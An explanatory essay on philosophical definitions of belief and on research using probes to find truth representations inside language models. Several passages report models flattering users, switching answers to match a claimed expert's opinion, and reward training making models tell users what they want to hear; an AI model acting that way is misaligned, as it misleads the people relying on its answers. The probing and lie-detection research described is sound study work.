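# Three definitions of belief: taking a proposition to be true, aiming at truth, and playing a causal role

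## Propositions, attitudes and what a definition of belief has to do

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has towards whatever she takes to be the case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in everyday English "I believe that..." tends to signal either faith-like conviction or doubt. The philosophical term implies neither, and most of the beliefs it covers are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief interests philosophers and cognitive scientists because so many explanations of behaviour rely on it. For example, we might explain Sydney's walk to the fridge by saying that she wanted a beer and believed there was one inside.

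Most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a state of mind made up of an attitude and a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove", but he and a modern English speaker who thinks that the earth moves believe the same thing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. One person's particular episode of thinking is therefore not a proposition, since nobody else can have that same episode. Facts are not propositions either, since they cannot be false and people sometimes believe falsehoods.

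The case that propositions exist rests partly on ordinary inferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles believes everything Thomas says, and Thomas said that cats purr, so Charles believes that cats purr. The argument is clearly valid, and the simplest explanation is that "that cats purr" picks out one thing, which Thomas said and Charles believes. But G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, who both defended propositions early in their careers, came to feel that when someone believes something false, there is no object for the believer to be related to. The dispute is still open, but a definition of belief needs only something true or false that two thinkers can share.

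A more practical problem is how finely to distinguish propositions. If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, then all mathematical truths are one proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1, which seems absurd. Robert Stalnaker, who defends this view of propositions, replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, but few philosophers have agreed with him.

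A proposition is the content of an attitude, and different attitudes can have the same content. For example, four people might have different attitudes to the proposition that the 8:15 train is late. A woman on the platform believes it because she has read the departure board. A man running for the station hopes it is true. A clerk supposes it to work out whether passengers for the coast would miss their connection. A child imagines it as part of a story about a landslide. If the train is on time, only the woman is mistaken.

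Philosophers write the general form as "S has attitude A to p", where S is the thinker and p the proposition. A definition of belief defines one value of A. The choice of A can matter a great deal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a machine that believes a war has broken out, which is very different from a machine that has the war as a goal.

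### Stored belief, credence and direction of fit

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Philosophers call a belief "dispositional" or "standing" when the believer has it stored, and "occurrent" when it is active in her thinking. Some beliefs seem to be neither stored nor active. Most adults believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, but it seems implausible that anyone stores each of these beliefs separately. A common proposal is that a person believes such things implicitly if she could quickly derive them from what she has stored. Because quickness is a matter of degree, implicit belief has no sharp boundary.

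Confidence comes in degrees too. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to interpret the number is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to $0.75 for the ticket.

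A lottery example suggests that belief is not the same as high credence. A woman holds one of ten thousand tickets in a fair draw. Her credence that she will lose is 0.9999, yet many people find it natural to say that she regards the matter as open and does not believe she will lose. She does believe that her son is at school, with a credence of perhaps 0.98. No credence threshold for belief fits both judgments, because any threshold low enough to include her belief about her son also includes the proposition that she will lose. Those who do not share the intuition about the lottery can keep the threshold. Philosophers still dispute whether either belief or credence reduces to the other, so anyone who measures "belief" has to say which of the two they are measuring.

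Belief differs from desire in what philosophers call direction of fit. In the usual illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both the list and the detective's record include butter but the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and the detective has made one in the record and should correct it. Beliefs are like the record in that they ought to match the world, while desires are like the list in that the world has to change to satisfy them.

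Supposing and imagining fit this scheme less well. Both represent the train as late, as belief does, and neither calls for the train to be late. But the clerk has no reason to drop his supposition when the 8:15 arrives on time. Direction of fit distinguishes the woman on the platform from the man who is running, but something more is needed to distinguish her from the clerk and the child.

### Three definitions and three tests

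Philosophers have offered three main answers to the question of what makes a state a belief.

- On the truth-taking account, to believe p is to take p to be true.
- On the truth-aiming account, a state is a belief because truth is its goal, its function or its standard of correctness (Bernard Williams's phrase is that beliefs aim at truth).
- On the causal-role account, which applies to belief the general theory of mind called functionalism, a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it causes, together with other attitudes.

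These definitions can be combined, and often are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, but also says that beliefs are unified by their role in producing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a norm of truth is only one necessary condition on belief, so it is compatible with most accounts of what else belief requires. A philosopher could hold that believing a proposition is taking it to be true, that taking it to be true consists in being in a state with a certain causal role, and that such a state is defective when its content is false. The accounts become rivals when someone claims that one of them is complete on its own or explains the others.

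A definition can also serve as a specification, which is a set of conditions that determine whether a given system believes a given proposition. This is harder than capturing what the word "belief" means, and three tests help assess how well a definition does it.

A definition of belief must first separate belief from desire, supposition, imagining and guessing. Guessing is easy to overlook. If you ask a stranger in another town whether the 8:15 is late and insist on an answer, he may say "yes" with no idea whether it is. The woman on the platform, who believes the train is late, would give the same answer. When the evidence consists mostly of sentences, as it does with a chatbot, a definition that doesn't distinguish guessing from believing will lead us to attribute beliefs too readily.

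A definition of belief must also allow false beliefs. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. But it is still a belief, and a definition that counted a state as the belief that p only when p was true would make error impossible. This is a danger in practice because the easiest way to check a supposed belief-detector is to see whether its readings match the facts.

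Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions under which a state inside a language model counts as belief-like. One condition is accuracy, but they require it only on questions where the model ought to be right, so the model can still be wrong about other subjects. They compare this to trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room and assumes nothing about his views on monetary policy. The drawback is that investigators tune their method on easy, settled truths and then have to trust it on contested questions, where they would most like an answer.

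The remaining test is whether someone can apply the specification without already knowing the system's beliefs. David Lewis posed this problem in 1974 with an imaginary man called Karl. Given all the physical facts about Karl, we have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed the interpreter only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers's version for machines starts from the computation a system carries out and the system's relevant surroundings.

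Defining a belief by the behavior it produces risks circularity. Someone who believes the train is late will stroll to the station only if she also wants to catch that train and believes her kitchen clock is right. We therefore have to know her other attitudes before we can apply the definition, and each of those attitudes raises the same difficulty.

One way to make a start is to check whether a system's apparent credences are coherent. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even. It is certainly one or the other, though, so a coherent thinker's credences must satisfy

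credence(odd) + credence(even) = 1.

An investigator can check this sum without knowing the true answer or assuming anything about what the system believes. But passing the check is weak evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties satisfy the same rule, such as being true in some other possible world.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from behaviour and examines whether a model's different outputs are compatible with one underlying belief state from which they can all be predicted. The method does not require a list of the model's beliefs in advance. The paper acknowledges that the method is limited to prediction, and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

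### How a language model works

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce a longer text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model would generally say, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with any one sample from them.

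The model makes its prediction through a long series of arithmetic operations. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through stages called layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the lists for later ones, so the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it, and then transforms each list separately. The final list for the last token determines the prediction.

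The computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are multipliers that set how much each incoming number counts, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are the results of the arithmetic for one text. In the simplest case, a unit that receives the numbers x₁ and x₂ has an activation that depends on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. Chalmers matches this distinction to the one between stored and active attitudes, so that in a neural network the weights would encode the stored attitudes and the activations the active ones. Researchers can read both sets of numbers exactly and alter them to see what changes in the output, which nobody can do with a brain. But knowing the numbers is not enough to know what, if anything, they represent.

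Training sets a model's weights, and its first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage, checks the probability p that the model assigned to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise p. The usual measure of error is −log p, which in natural logarithms is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. This compares the prediction with the text in the same way for an encyclopedia as for a horoscope.

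Developers then train the model further, first on examples of instructions with good answers and then by reward. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. A second model that has learned to predict the ratings usually takes over some of the rating eventually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Lin argues that reward training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned from text, so it is a mistake to picture it as a removable filter over a neutral core. Rewarding answers that people like is also not quite the same as rewarding true ones, and Herrmann and Levinstein remark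 that these methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

After training, the developer freezes the weights. A conversation then changes only the activations, and the next conversation starts from the same state as the last, unless the product around the model saves notes and feeds them back in as text.

These facts do not settle whether a model believes anything. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a training process selects for with how the resulting system succeeds. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. Their reply only answers Shanahan's objection, and they accept that models may turn out to have nothing belief-like inside. While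 the question remains open, Chalmers suggests that people studying it speak of a system's "models", "goals" and "probabilities" where they would speak of a person's beliefs, desires and credences. He notes that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal.

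## Belief as taking a proposition to be true

Philosophers who agree on little else about belief accept that to believe something is to take it to be true or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also puts it, to regard it as true. They disagree about how much this definition explains. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, considers it a useful starting point but not much of an account by itself.

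The formula is also ambiguous. It can mean any of the following:

- To believe p is to believe that p is true.
- To believe p is to regard p as true, in a sense we can explain without mentioning belief.
- To believe p is to hold p true, and holding true is a basic attitude that nobody can analyse further.

### Believing that p is true

Bernard Williams held that to believe that p is to believe that p is true. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* agrees and adds that nobody can be said to believe something she thinks is false. This seems right as an observation. A woman on a train platform who believes the 8:15 is late would say yes if you asked her whether that is true.

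If taking a proposition to be true means believing that it is true, the definition faces a dilemma. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, sets out this dilemma in explaining why David Velleman rejects this reading. Suppose that believing that the train is late and believing that it is true that the train is late are distinct states, each with its own mental representation. Let p₀ be the proposition that the train is late, and let pₙ₊₁ be the proposition that pₙ is true. If believing a proposition always requires believing that it is true, then believing p₀ requires believing p₁, which requires believing p₂, and so on without end. A person would need infinitely many mental representations just to believe that the train is late. If the two states are instead the same, there is no regress, but the definition is circular because "she believes that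 p is true" only restates "she believes that p".

The definition fails even if the woman believes p₁, p₂ and the rest implicitly, without storing them, as most adults believe that there are fewer than eleven planets. The infinite series is then no longer a problem, but she has the implicit beliefs only because she could derive them from a belief she has already stored, so they cannot be what makes the stored state a belief.

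Small children pose a further difficulty for this definition. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, point out that nobody can have an attitude about her own beliefs without the concept of belief, and that small children arguably have beliefs but lack that concept. Similarly, a toddler who believes there is milk in the cup may have no concept of truth to apply to that proposition.

Even if a philosopher could answer all this, the definition would not pick out belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, hoping that p is hoping that p is true, and imagining that p is imagining that p is true. The man running for the station hopes it is true that the train is late, and the child with the landslide story imagines that it is true. Adding "is true" to what each of them has in mind does not change how their attitudes differ.

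Peter Geach observes, in a passage quoted in Speaks's *The Normativity of Content and 'the Frege Point'*, that a thought can have the same content whether or not the thinker assents to it. The words "is true" belong to the content, so adding them does not turn a thought into a belief. Belief differs from hope in the attitude, which no addition to the content can supply. If we added "and this really is so", a child who imagines something could imagine that too.

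### Regarding p as true

The alternative is to use "true" to describe the attitude. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) divide propositional attitudes into cognitive ones, which treat a proposition as true, and conative ones such as desire, which treat it as something to be made true. This is one way to explain direction of fit, so it separates belief from desire but not from supposing or imagining.

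The clerk treats the train's lateness as a fact while he calculates, and the child does the same in her story. Shah and Velleman call the attitude shared by the clerk, the child and the woman on the platform "acceptance", though other philosophers use the word in other senses. Singh gives everyday cases of the same kind. A lawyer accepts in the courtroom that his client is innocent, a philosopher assumes during an argument that there are objective moral facts, and someone imagines that she has a million dollars.

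One might object that these people do not literally regard the proposition as true. Velleman's answer relies on his proposal that to accept p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p were true. Many philosophers describe belief's role in producing action this way. If supposing and imagining also play this role, it cannot distinguish belief from them.

Velleman's main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant. She imagines that a nearby chair is a pail of water and that her arm is a trunk, she wishes to drink, and she moves her arm towards the chair. Velleman says that she is moved by the thought "here is a pail of water", which she imagines but does not believe. A rival explanation is that she wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants behave. Velleman has three objections to this explanation. It makes the child "depressingly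 unchildlike", because she only acts a part and never enters into the game. It doesn't explain how children invent new ways of pretending. It also suggests that people who distinguish fact from fiction more firmly should be better at pretending, but adults do so more firmly than children and are usually worse at pretending.

Velleman also uses cases involving adults. In one, taken from David Hume, a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage knows that the cage is secure but clings to the bars anyway. Velleman interprets him as imagining that he is falling and wanting not to fall. Because the man has a real desire, and not just a wish, the case counts against defining belief and imagination by saying that beliefs produce action together with desires, while imaginings do so only together with wishes.

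Velleman concludes that belief is acceptance with the aim of accepting only what is true. Someone who doubts that belief requires this aim can still agree that regarding a proposition as true, as he defines it, is too broad to define belief.

### Does imagining really work like belief?

Many objections to this argument concern its claim about action. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* reports an objection from Rosen that adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table do not run for cover, even though they want to avoid being eaten. Scientists who conjecture that a hypothesis is true test it rather than act as if it were true. Velleman replies that these people also have opposing beliefs, such as the belief that there is no bear. But on his account, believing and imagining give rise to the same dispositions. The handout objects that he therefore cannot explain why the belief, rather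 than the imagining, determines what they do.

Glüer and Wikforss add that it is no accident that imagining comes with an opposing belief. A child who imagines that the chair is a pail of water normally believes it is not one. She could not normally believe it was a pail while knowing it was a chair. So imagining p does not ordinarily dispose anyone to act as if p were true. A person who does act that way needs a further desire to act out the fantasy.

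They also argue that imaginings are isolated from the rest of a person's thinking. The child does not expect the chair to contain anything wet, though she would if she believed it was a pail of water. Someone who imagines being an eagle and would love to fly does not jump off a cliff. Velleman suggests that people learn to restrain their imaginings as they grow up. Glüer and Wikforss counter with evidence that children of fifteen months, who have only just begun to pretend, already know they are pretending when they use pieces of cloth as pillows.

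Part of the trouble is the phrase "act as if p were true". O'Brien argues in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief* that it does not pick out a single role in producing action. The elephant game supports her claim, because two children can both act as if the chair were a pail of water and yet do quite different things. A child who believed that it was a pail might worry about the carpet or get a cup, while the child who is pretending waves an arm at it.

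Hume's cage is harder to dismiss, because the man behaves just as we would expect if he thought he was falling. But he may not be imagining anything. Tamar Gendler describes a tourist who has no doubt that a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon is safe but cannot make himself walk out on it. She explains his recoil by an "alief", an innate or habitual response to how things appear, which does not involve accepting any proposition. If the man in the cage is like the tourist, he clings to the bars without regarding it as true that he is falling. Glüer and Wikforss suspect that aliefs are hard to tell apart from irrational beliefs. If the man irrationally believes he is falling, the example doesn't help Velleman either, because Velleman needs a state that moves people to act and is not a belief.

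These replies work better for imagining than for supposing. The clerk can suppose that the train is late when he has no idea whether it is, or even when he thinks it probably is. *Doxastic Normativity*, a reply to Shah and Velleman, has an argument that covers his case. If someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action is the only means to it, she has some reason to intend that action, but she has no such reason if she only supposes that it is the only means. If the woman on the platform wants to reach the coast tonight and believes that a taxi is now the only way to get there, she has a reason to call one. The clerk might also want to reach the coast, and might suppose for the sake of his calculation that a taxi is the only way, but that supposition gives him no reason to call one.

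Together, these points count strongly against Velleman's claim that supposing and imagining move us to act just as belief does, but they give less support to the definition of belief as regarding as true. In Velleman's broad sense, "regarding as true" covers the clerk and the child. A narrower sense that excludes them needs explaining, and his critics have explained it by describing how belief works in reasoning and action.

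### Holding true as a basic attitude

One could also say that believing is simply holding true, that supposing and imagining are something else, and that the demand for further analysis is a mistake. Some facts about language support the idea that supposing is not holding true. Someone setting up a puzzle can say "I assume that the 8:15 is late, but it isn't", whereas "I believe that the 8:15 is late, but it isn't" sounds absurd. This difference would make sense if believing, unlike assuming, involved a claim about how things are.

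The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Glüer and Wikforss, and Hamid Vahid, among the philosophers who identify believing with holding true. Both positions go beyond this identification. Glüer and Wikforss want to analyse belief entirely in terms of its role, which is to respond to evidence and to provide reasons for action and for further beliefs.

Vahid agrees with Velleman that when we suppose or imagine something, we regard it as true, but he says that we do so for different reasons than when we believe it. We assume something for the sake of an argument and imagine it for the sake of what it moves us to do, but when we believe something we regard it as true for its own sake. This seems to get some ordinary cases wrong. A person who daydreams on a train may have no further purpose, and she does not thereby believe what she daydreams. Conversely, a patient may believe he will recover,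 and hold that belief largely because it comforts him. Vahid could reply that the comfort causes the belief but is not the patient's purpose in holding it. But then he would need to explain what it is to regard something as true *for* a purpose, and it is hard to see how he could do so without relying on the difference between believing and pretending.

Inwardly affirming a proposition is as broad as accepting it, so it also falls short as an explanation of holding true that doesn't mention belief. Shah and Velleman observe that people can affirm whatever they like when they tell themselves a story, and can end up with a lasting fantasy as a result.

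A more promising idea, which Singh mentions in connection with Michael Bratman's work, is that to believe p is to regard it as true in every context. The lawyer who accepts his client's innocence in court might not trust the client with his wallet afterwards. This definition handles many cases, but some of them require us to distinguish contexts finely. A careful gun owner treats a gun as loaded every time he picks it up, even when he has just emptied it. We can tell he doesn't believe it is loaded because he would happily bet that it is empty, so the definition has to count betting on the gun and handling it as different contexts.

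Supposition also depends on belief. The clerk uses the timetable, which he believes, to work out what would follow if the 8:15 were late. Under that supposition he concludes that the passengers for the coast will miss their connection, but he doesn't tell them so, because he believes only that they will miss it *if* the train is late. He can use his beliefs freely when he reasons under a supposition, but he comes to believe the conclusions only with an "if" attached. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, claims something similar about action: a person's beliefs determine whether and when she acts on what she imagines. For example, the child stops pretending to be an elephant when she believes that dinner is ready.

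That suggests a way to pick out belief without using the word. Among all the states in which a thinker treats propositions as true, beliefs are the ones that the others draw on and that determine when the others are active. This answers the charge of circularity. It is also a causal-role account, since it identifies beliefs by their effects on other states.

It can be acceptable to leave "taking" unexplained. Geometry textbooks often leave "point" undefined, which works because the axioms specify how points are related to lines. Similarly, a philosopher who treats holding true as basic can add principles, for example that someone who holds p true does not normally also hold its negation true, or that she relies on p when she decides what to do. But then most of the account's content comes from these principles, and they too describe a role.

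The bare definition is still enough for many purposes in philosophy. It distinguishes belief from desire and leaves room for false beliefs. It also explains why two people disagree if one believes p and the other believes not-p, but may not disagree if they only imagine these things.

Defining belief as taking a proposition to be true is not enough to specify which states are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary robot that stores a sentence, in its own machine language, meaning that the chemical formula of water is H₂O. Suppose that its memory also contains a sentence meaning that the formula is H₃O, for use in a quiz about common mistakes. An engineer who can read both sentences, but has only this definition to go on, cannot tell which one the robot believes. A tag reading "true" beside one of them would not settle the matter by itself, because the robot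 could store a tagged sentence as part of a story. The tag is evidence of belief only if the robot relies on the sentences that carry it, for instance when someone asks what water is made of.

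## Looking for a mark of truth inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein specify what it would take for a language model to have a tag that it relies on. They propose that a model has an internal representation of truth if it can mark a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the mark along with other information to determine its output. They think it would make sense to attribute beliefs to a model if someone found such a mark in it.

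They accept that many accounts of belief require no internal mark. They look for one in language models because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs from the outside don't work there. One of these is to pay people for forecasts. Someone announces a number x for the proposition that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is c, her expected payment is

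c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²) = 1 − c + 2cx − x²,

which is highest when x = c. Anyone who wants the money therefore does best to announce her real credence. But a language model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. What investigators do have is complete access to its activations.

### How researchers train and read a probe

A probe is a small program, separate from the model, that uses some of the model's activations to predict whether a sentence is true, without access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering.

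Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a simple kind of probe. They took 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and labelled each one 1 for true or 0 for false. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 32 layers, and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where they can draw on the whole sentence. Each sentence produced a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. They subtracted the average list from each one to leave only the differences between sentences, then trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the sentences.

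The probe's reading for a sentence is

σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The h's are the sentence's activations after the subtraction, the w's are the probe's weights, and σ converts the total into a reading between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the w's until true sentences get readings near 1 and false ones get readings near 0. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. A sentence with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 2.5 and a reading of about 0.92. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Sentences that lie further along it get higher readings.

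Poulis and colleagues then tested the probes on the remaining 478 sentences. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe separates the sentences perfectly but gives the false ones the higher readings.

The labels record which sentences are true, so the probe learns to read whatever in the activations goes with truth on those sentences. It is a further question whether this amounts to what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for answering it:

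- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. This rules out marks that have too little to do with the facts to explain why the model answers well.
- Coherence: a high reading for p should go with a low one for not-p, sentences that mean the same should get the same reading, and the method should also work on compounds such as "p and q". This rules out marks that depend on wording.
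- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work across subjects. This rules out a patchwork with one mark for cities and another for numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the mark, in a role appropriate for belief, when it works out its output. This rules out information that is present in the activations but does nothing.

A mark can satisfy each of these to some degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it does, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

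### Why accuracy and coherence are not enough

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the first probes for truth in 2023, and they relied on accuracy alone. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They applied it to two models of about seven billion weights each and tried five different layers. To check that the probe had not just learned about particular subjects, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, and it was very accurate.

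Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. The data included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". In an earlier paper, they added negated sentences and tested the probes again. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This was no better than chance, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

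A probe might learn to detect whether a sentence mentions things that belong together, such as Paris and France, instead of whether the sentence is true. It would do very well on sentences without "not", but it would also give a high reading to "Paris is not in France", because that sentence still mentions both.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach in 2022, which used coherence and needed no labels. They took pairs of statements that could not both be true, such as a claim and its denial, and searched for a probe whose two readings, p⁺ and p⁻, added up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would pass this test, so they also penalised indecision. The total penalty for a pair was

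(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

This is attractive because it could in principle work on questions nobody knows the answer to. But the penalty stays the same if we swap the two readings in every pair, so the method can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method, too, failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

Adding negations to the data is easy, but many other properties would still coincide with truth on any set of sentences that researchers can use. Researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to label sentences reliably, and most settled facts are also widely believed. A probe that detected "most Westerners believe this" would score just as well on "Paris is in France" as one that detected truth. It would also be roughly coherent, since people who believe that Paris is in France don't believe that it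 isn't. So we can't tell from accuracy and coherence which of the two properties the probe has found.

One could try to distinguish a mark of truth from a mark of popularity by using sentences about popular misconceptions, where the two differ. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) included one such test set, TruthfulQA, among the four they used in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Before they altered the wording, their probes scored at least 0.75 on all four, which counts against the idea that models mark only what is popular. But the probes could be detecting what the scientific community accepts rather than what is true, since both would give the same answers about these misconceptions. Each new test set can rule out some alternative explanations, but others will remain.

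### Does one mark work for every subject?

A mark of truth that worked the same way on every subject would help, because researchers could use it where nobody has labels. Since the negation test, they have mostly studied how well probes generalize to sentences unlike those they were trained on.

Negation has turned out to be manageable. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic also worked on other topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned whether the probe caused the original failure, and proposed that success depends more on the model being probed. It trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes transferred well across simple logical changes but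 less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions.

Their own experiments suggest that the depth of the layer matters a lot. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, because they labelled nearly every true sentence false and nearly every false one true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The early activations seem to reflect something about the sentence's structure, which the model separates from truth only in later layers. But depth can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Herrmann and Levinstein had also tried several layers.

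Probes do worse on harder sentences. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three. But Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer these questions. Someone who has not worked out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) has no belief about whether it equals 13, so a probe that finds no mark of truth in her has not missed anything. The poor scores may mean that the models had no view on the harder sentences, or that they had one in a form these probes couldn't detect.

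Haller and colleagues tested whether the weakness is in the probes or in the models. They altered sentences by adding typing errors, negating them, reversing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. Then they trained new probes on the altered sentences, so that a low score could not result from a mismatch between training and testing. Across more than 2,000 probes and ten models, true and false sentences became harder to separate as the sentences became less like ordinary text. They measured how unlike ordinary text a sentence was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the sentence's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. The decline also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly. This is a serious problem for the idea that the probes detect beliefs, because a person who knows that Paris is in France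 does not stop knowing it when she reads a sentence with a spelling mistake.

A probe can also work on too many kinds of sentence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In a model with 70 billion weights, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The fictional sentences included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in Tolkien's novel. Perhaps the model treats this as short for "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which anyone who knows the book believes. But if a probe gives high readings for both facts and events in stories, we can't use a high reading to distinguish the woman on the platform from the child with the landslide story.

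The same probes did poorly at detecting flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its usual answers. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an opinion, for example "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley... I believe the answer is (A)". They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 at telling the switched answers from those the model had kept. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues concluded that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

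The model may not have been lying, however. A student who changes her answer because a mathematician disagrees with her may simply have changed her mind. If the model did the same, the ordinary probes correctly detected nothing wrong. The joint probe's success shows that something in the activations distinguishes the switched answers from the others, but it could be a sign of deference rather than falsehood. To decide between these interpretations, we would need independent evidence of what the model believed after reading the user's message.

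Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. They expect that a representation that seems non-uniform when tested with simple probes could count as uniform under better methods. For example, researchers with a theory of which layer to read for which kind of sentence could apply it across subjects. A model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single mark for them.

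### What happens in a long conversation

Most of these experiments used single sentences, whereas people use language models mainly in conversation. One difficulty this creates is choosing where in the text to take the reading. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes failed on slightly longer prompts unless the lie came at the very end, and that adding the same key phrase to the end of every prompt made the probes work much better. It tested only two models, each with eight billion weights.

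A more fundamental difficulty is that a probe's reading for the same claim can reverse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, using yes-or-no questions with right and wrong answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

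The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, to find a direction that tracked the facts in both cases. They then gave the model conversations it had not produced, presented as its own. In one, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Readings for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same throughout, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way. It got 77.8% of the chakra questions right without the conversation and none right after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

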